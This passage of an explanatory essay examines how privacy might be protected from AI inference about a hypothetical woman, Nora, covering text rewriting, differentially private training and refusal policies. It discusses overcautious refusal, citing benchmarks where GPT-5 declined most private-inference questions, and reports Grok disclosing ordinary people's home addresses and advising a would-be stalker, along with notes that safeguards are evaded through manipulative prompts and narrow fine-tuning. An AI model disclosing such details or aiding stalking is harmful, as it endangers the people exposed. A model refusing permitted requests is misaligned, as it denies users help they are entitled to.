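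Automatic methods have improved. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called TRACE, which asks a model to infer something about the writer and explain its reasoning, rewrites the words that gave the answer away, and then repeats. On invented comments, with GPT-3.5 doing the rewriting, TRACE reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 28%, while an earlier method reduced it to 39%. With GPT-4o doing the rewriting, the earlier method did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 26% compared with 27% for TRACE.

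Some of the accuracy that remains after rewriting is chance rather than leakage. TRACE cut one open model's accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but its accuracy on gender only from 79% to 53%. If the sample had about as many men as women, 53% is close to chance, and no rewriting could be expected to do much better. Yan and colleagues, however, treat the gender result as a weakness of rewriting.

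Another defense adds a string of words or characters to the end of a text to make a model refuse to infer anything. Combined with TRACE, it brought inference accuracy below 5% on several open models. However, the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, and an attacker who notices the string can delete it.

All of these tools protect the author of a text. None of the experiments tested whether they could hide a fact about the author's sister, and Nora can't run them on posts that aren't hers. Ruth could use them on Nora's behalf, but the posts would become less useful to Ruth, because other forum members need to know about the illness to help.

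A vaguer post might also protect Nora less than Ruth expects. Ruth could replace "our mother" with "a relative on our mother's side". If the relative is an aunt who inherited the disease, Nora's mother has a one-in-two chance of having it too, and Nora has a one-in-four chance. A reader who thinks the relative is equally likely to be the mother or the aunt would put Nora's risk at 37.5%, which is lower than the 50% implied by "our mother" but still far above a stranger's risk.

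### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also limit what a model learns from any one text during training, so that nobody has to ask for removal later. Google did this with VaultGemma, a small open model released in September 2025. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), each training step used about 518,000 sequences of text. The software calculated how each sequence would change the weights, scaled down any change that exceeded a fixed limit, combined the changes and added random noise.

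This gave VaultGemma differential privacy with ε no higher than 2 and an allowance for failure of about one in nine billion. That is much weaker protection than the ε of 0.1 in the patient registry example. If an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the training data include a sequence revealing Jean's diagnosis, studying the model could raise that to as much as 45%, ignoring the allowance for failure. This is the worst case, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

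The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many. If Jean's diagnosis might be in two sequences, the observer's limit rises from 45% to 86%. The sampling procedure could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. A story that Ruth tells in 30 posts therefore gets almost no formal protection.

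Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better where a developer can tell whose data is whose. That would cover all of Ruth's posts together, but a cousin's posts and the dental supplier's staff list would count separately. To protect everything about Nora together, the developer would first have to find every text about her, and deletion has the same problem.

Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorisation. Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most such samples probably appeared only once, and models rarely memorise those anyway. They tested about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9%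 for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained without differential privacy. Google's guarantee never covered repeated text, so this result doesn't break it, but it suggests that a model trained this way could still memorise a family story copied across many websites.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 simple prompts, such as a common first name followed by a request for contact details. Two of the answers matched real people. The researchers couldn't check whether those details were in the training data, so the model may have guessed them.

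The noise makes the model less capable. On a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly, against 40% for a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Differential privacy can also make a model produce more false claims. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues gave an older model further training on Wikipedia articles and asked it to write about some of their subjects. For recent AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% with ε at 16, and 31.6% with ε at 8, the strictest setting. The model had scored 32.9% before the further training, so it learned nothing measurable about these topics at the strictest setting. VaultGemma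 also produced more false claims than comparable models trained without differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact has to recur several times before such a model learns it, and that the models often produced false claims in place of facts they hadn't learned.

A model trained with differential privacy would be unlikely to repeat what Ruth wrote in a single post, but it might make up an illness for the family instead. It could still guess things about Nora from her job, age and town, because this training leaves in place the general patterns that link those details to other traits.

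## Having the model decline to infer

A developer that can't remove a model's ability to guess things about Nora can still train the model to refuse, which means declining a request it could fulfil. Unlike deletion, refusal can cover guesses based on people like Nora, because the model only has to recognise the kind of question, and the developer doesn't have to find every text behind the answer. But the model can still make the guesses, and it usually doesn't know who is asking.

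### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and it requires them to refuse requests for people's private or sensitive details, even those anyone could find online. The rule covers Nora even though she has never used a chatbot. Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

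Needless refusals also count as errors. A model should give the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number, and it should list estate agents who advertise their services. If someone asks for the home addresses and credit card details of a firm's whole staff in order to propose a business partnership, the model should withhold them but still suggest how to approach the firm.

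The rule has an exception for material that users supply. If someone uploads a directory of former students, the model should extract the names and phone numbers on request, because the user already has them. But it should not add private information or infer what is missing. On a strict reading, a user could paste in Ruth's posts and the dental supplier's staff list and get a summary of both, but the model should not add that Nora is at risk.

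Anthropic's general aim in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a model that is very helpful but avoids unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Its usage policy specifically forbids customers to collect non-public contact details, health data or biometric data without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations*, an archived copy of the clause. OpenAI's usage policy forbids customers to profile people or aggregate their private information without authorisation, and to build face recognition databases without consent (ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy Aggregation and Profiling*). Usage policies bind the customer, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec guides the model itself.

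xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has been less specific. Its terms of service prohibit "violating a person's privacy". Its description of Grok's safeguards mentions filters for harmful requests, but did not list stalking or requests for personal information among them in December 2025, according to Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*.

A user might ask a model to identify someone from their face, give their address, guess a sensitive trait or compile a profile of them. Models that refuse one of these requests often comply with another.

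### Naming a face

In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name Barack Obama in a photograph, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL named him. GPT-4.1 and Claude also declined to name Mark Zuckerberg, his wife Priscilla Chan and the cast of a film, although both models could recognise them. Gemini named everyone correctly, but Mistral mistook Chan for a Meta executive.

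None of the six models named a man who was not famous. They probably couldn't recognise him, so this isn't evidence that they would refuse to name an ordinary person. For now, Nora's main protection against being named from her face is that models haven't learned it. A model that could search the web might find a picture with her name attached, and whether it refused to name her would matter only then.

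### Giving an address

Dupré used simple prompts to ask the free web version of Grok for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Grok gave ten current home addresses, seven former ones and four work addresses. In 12 cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names, and it flatly declined only once. These figures add up to 34, so at least one search must fall into two categories. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests, though Dupré does not report how many.

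Grok also returned phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses that the user had not asked for. A question about Ruth could therefore expose Nora even if the person asking had never heard of her.

Many of the people affected had probably not supplied the information themselves. Sherman (2026) notes in *Dear Chatbots* that Grok's answers cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses. Data brokers copy public records, link them to named people and sell the results, often for a few dollars or less. The results for Grok directly measure what a chatbot discloses about ordinary people whose details came from elsewhere, although they involve lookup rather than inference.

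In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four declined. Gemini's reply called personal privacy and safety "a core priority". But the request named nobody, so none of the models could have given a useful address. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named several data brokers. GPT-5.2 first described such services only in general terms, then named ten after another question. Sherman thinks GPT-5.2 did slightly better, because each extra step adds effort to a search.

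### Guessing a sensitive trait

*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models refuse to connect private facts to a person. The researchers invented 40 people and created ten images and a written description for each. The models had to work out, for example, whether two images showed the same person, or what one private attribute implied about another. The overall score counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

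| Model | Refused | Correct, counting refusals as wrong | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45% | 46% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 83% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL | 1% | 87% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 84% | 85% |

Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5's refusal rate as 50%, which fits its other two scores better. Whichever figure is right, GPT-5 was at least as capable as the models that answered nearly everything. Its refusals hid that ability, whereas successful unlearning would have removed it.

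The questions closest to the inference about Nora's disease asked a model to derive one private attribute from another. In English, GPT-5 refused 93% of them, GPT-4o 63%, Claude Sonnet 4 36%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1%. The paper lists these rates under the task of deciding whether images show the same person, but the headings are almost certainly swapped. GPT-5 got 58% of the same-person questions right, which would be impossible if it had refused 93% of them.

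GPT-5 was much less cautious on other tasks, and refused only 11% of the English questions that required it to link a text with a picture. Across all the tasks, it refused 30% of questions when set to do little reasoning before answering, and 68% when set to do a lot. At the medium reasoning setting, it refused 43% of questions in English and 56% in Chinese, but a person's privacy should not depend on the language of the question.

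These tests used invented people and gave the models all the evidence along with the question. The results are therefore most relevant to a user who already has files about someone, whether or not that person supplied them. The tests didn't measure how often a model would refuse to search for evidence about a real person.

A model can decline to guess and still give other information. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a user shows a model a picture of a man and asks whether his style and ethnicity suggest that he is a smuggler. The safe answer describes his embroidered clothes and facial hair without mentioning crime.

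### Compiling a profile

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave models the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and asked for a profile of each. Without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused in 70% of cases and Qwen3 Coder in 97%. With search and extra reasoning switched on, neither refused any request. Gemini refused every request in its deep-research mode, in which a model reads many pages and writes a long report, but most other systems tested in that mode refused none.

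These refusals did little to protect the scientists. GPT-4o refused 10% of the requests without web search, and none of the facts it gave were correct. With search and reasoning, it refused no requests, and 92% of its facts were correct.

However, a model that profiles a scientist might not profile Nora. Scientists publish their work and advertise their jobs, so much of what the models found may have been information that a developer would want a model to provide. A fairer test of privacy would ask models to profile people who have no public role, and would count how many of the facts were private.

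A refusal rule also assumes that the user is the one who wants the information. Dupré reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026) that after a mother shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta AI prompted her to look into information about her own family. Training a model to decline such requests does not help if the surrounding product suggests them.

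### Sharing only what a task requires

An assistant at work can't refuse every request that involves personal data, because much of its job is to pass information on. It has to judge what is appropriate to share in each setting, which is the idea behind contextual integrity. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks. A task typically included four pieces of information the model needed to share and four sensitive ones it was supposed to withhold.

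Violation rates ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3, and the worst model leaked 27% of the sensitive information. Leaks tended to be more common where models shared more of the necessary information, with a correlation of 0.40. A low violation rate can therefore be partly due to a model sharing too little information of any kind. GPT-5.2 wrote the tasks and judged the answers, so its mistakes about what is private could have affected the scores.

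These tests concern information a model already has and don't measure inference. They still matter for people like Nora, who may appear in an employer's files without having chosen to share anything with the assistant or the colleague using it.

### The same question from different people

The question "Where does Nora Ellery live?" could come from a stalker, a journalist, a genealogist tracing a cousin, or Nora herself, checking what the chatbot gives out. The model can rarely verify who is asking.

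Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a private person's home address, and 50 of them mean harm. Refusing everyone turns away 199 harmless users for each dangerous one. That is still the right policy if helping a stalker find someone is more than 199 times as bad as inconveniencing a genealogist, which it plausibly is. The same policy would be wrong for the phone number of a mayor's office, since the harm is small and many people need the number.

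Refusing too much also disadvantages the people it is meant to protect. If a model declines all questions about private individuals, Nora can't find out what it would infer about her. The tool that Staufer and Morehouse built for EU residents works only if the model answers questions about named people. A developer could make an exception for people who prove their identity, but Nora would then have to give personal data to a company she has never dealt with.

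Patients and relatives can lose out too. A model that refuses to discuss hereditary disease whenever a user mentions a family member would be of little use to Ruth. Yet anyone who knows about her mother's diagnosis can apply a general explanation of the disease to Nora.

### What a list of protected people reveals

Developers could have a model refuse questions only about people who have asked for protection. OpenAI lets people request the removal of verifiable personal data from its models' output, and one possible way to carry out such requests is a blocklist of names that a chatbot won't discuss. But a blocklist would also reveal who is on it.

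Suppose one person in 1,000 is on a blocklist, and the chatbot always refuses to discuss them. It also refuses 1% of questions about everyone else. If it is asked one question about each of 100,000 people, it refuses for all 100 who are on the list and for 999 who aren't. A user who gets a refusal can therefore infer that the person has about a 9% chance of being listed, up from 0.1%. A refusal would prove that the person is listed if the chatbot never refused for any other reason, and would reveal nothing if it refused every question about a person.

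A model's refusal to infer can itself be revealing, just as a flat-hunter's silence about debts becomes more revealing as more people disclose theirs. This could endanger someone who joined the list to hide from a violent partner, because the partner would learn from the refusal that there was something to find.

The same problem arises if a model refuses only after finding something sensitive. If it answers "I found no sign of illness" about most people but declines to answer about Nora, the user can guess why. To avoid this, the model has to decide whether to refuse based on the question alone.

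A list of names also blocks answers about the wrong people. It would stop the chatbot from discussing any other Nora Ellery, including one who runs a business and wants customers to find her. But it might not stop the chatbot from answering a question about "Ruth's sister".

### Alternatives to a flat refusal

A model could discuss people only in their public roles. This works well for mayors and for estate agents who want customers, but it is less clear whether Nora's job counts as a public role. Her employer put her name and job online, yet she isn't looking for customers, and telling a stalker where she works could be as dangerous as telling them where she lives.

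The model could also answer but state how uncertain the answer is. This helps most when the model may have the wrong person or the wrong details. One man received calls for about a month from strangers looking for a lawyer, a designer or a locksmith, reportedly because Google's AI had given them his number (Monitor's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*). A warning that the number might be wrong could have spared him some of those calls. Stating the uncertainty would not help Nora, because the accurate statement, "she has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the disease", is what she wants to keep private.

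The model could also ask why the user wants to know, but a stalker can lie. If one in ten of the 50 dangerous users admitted the real reason, the model could refuse those five but would still help the other 45. Asking also fails if the model ignores an honest answer. In a follow-up to the address tests, Dupré found that Grok gave detailed advice to a user who openly asked how to stalk someone.

Under the Model Spec, a model should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, and it shouldn't reveal private information even for a good reason such as research. It may ask about the purpose to suggest another route, such as contacting a public office. When the person sought is a private individual, the best route may be to send them a message. GPT-5.2 offered to help Sherman write to the person and ask for the address. If the genealogist sent such a message through Ruth, Nora could decide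 whether to reply. The wait would probably do the genealogist little harm, and a stalker who tried the same thing would get nothing unless Nora agreed.

### Whom refusal protects

Refusal depends on the company that runs the model, but anyone can download some models and run them privately. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* describes how further training on a narrow set of examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Downloadable models often refuse little even without such training. Qwen3-VL, for example, refused only 1% of the questions in Sun and colleagues' tests. People have also evaded the safeguards of commercial chatbots in ways that could help stalkers, as Mehrotra reported in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (2026).

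A safeguard that some users can evade may still protect most of the people it covers. Before chatbots, getting someone's address from a data broker meant finding the right site, sorting through people with similar names and often paying. Grok did much of that work in one reply. Lermen and colleagues showed that identifying a forum user can cost only a few dollars. A refusal can add back some of the time and effort that the model saves.

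Suppose 1,000 people are idly curious about an acquaintance and ten are determined to find someone. If a refusal makes 90% of the curious and 20% of the determined give up, it prevents 902 of the 1,010 searches. But eight of the ten determined people carry on, and they are the ones most likely to do serious harm. An average across all searches would greatly overstate how well refusals protect a person with a stalker.

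In Nora's case, refusal is most useful against the curious neighbour, who will probably give up after one attempt and whose private questions the GDPR doesn't cover. It is least useful against an insurer that could save $2,000 by identifying her risk and can run a downloadable model on its own computers. A ban on using the estimate to set her premium would still apply to the insurer, whichever model produced the estimate.
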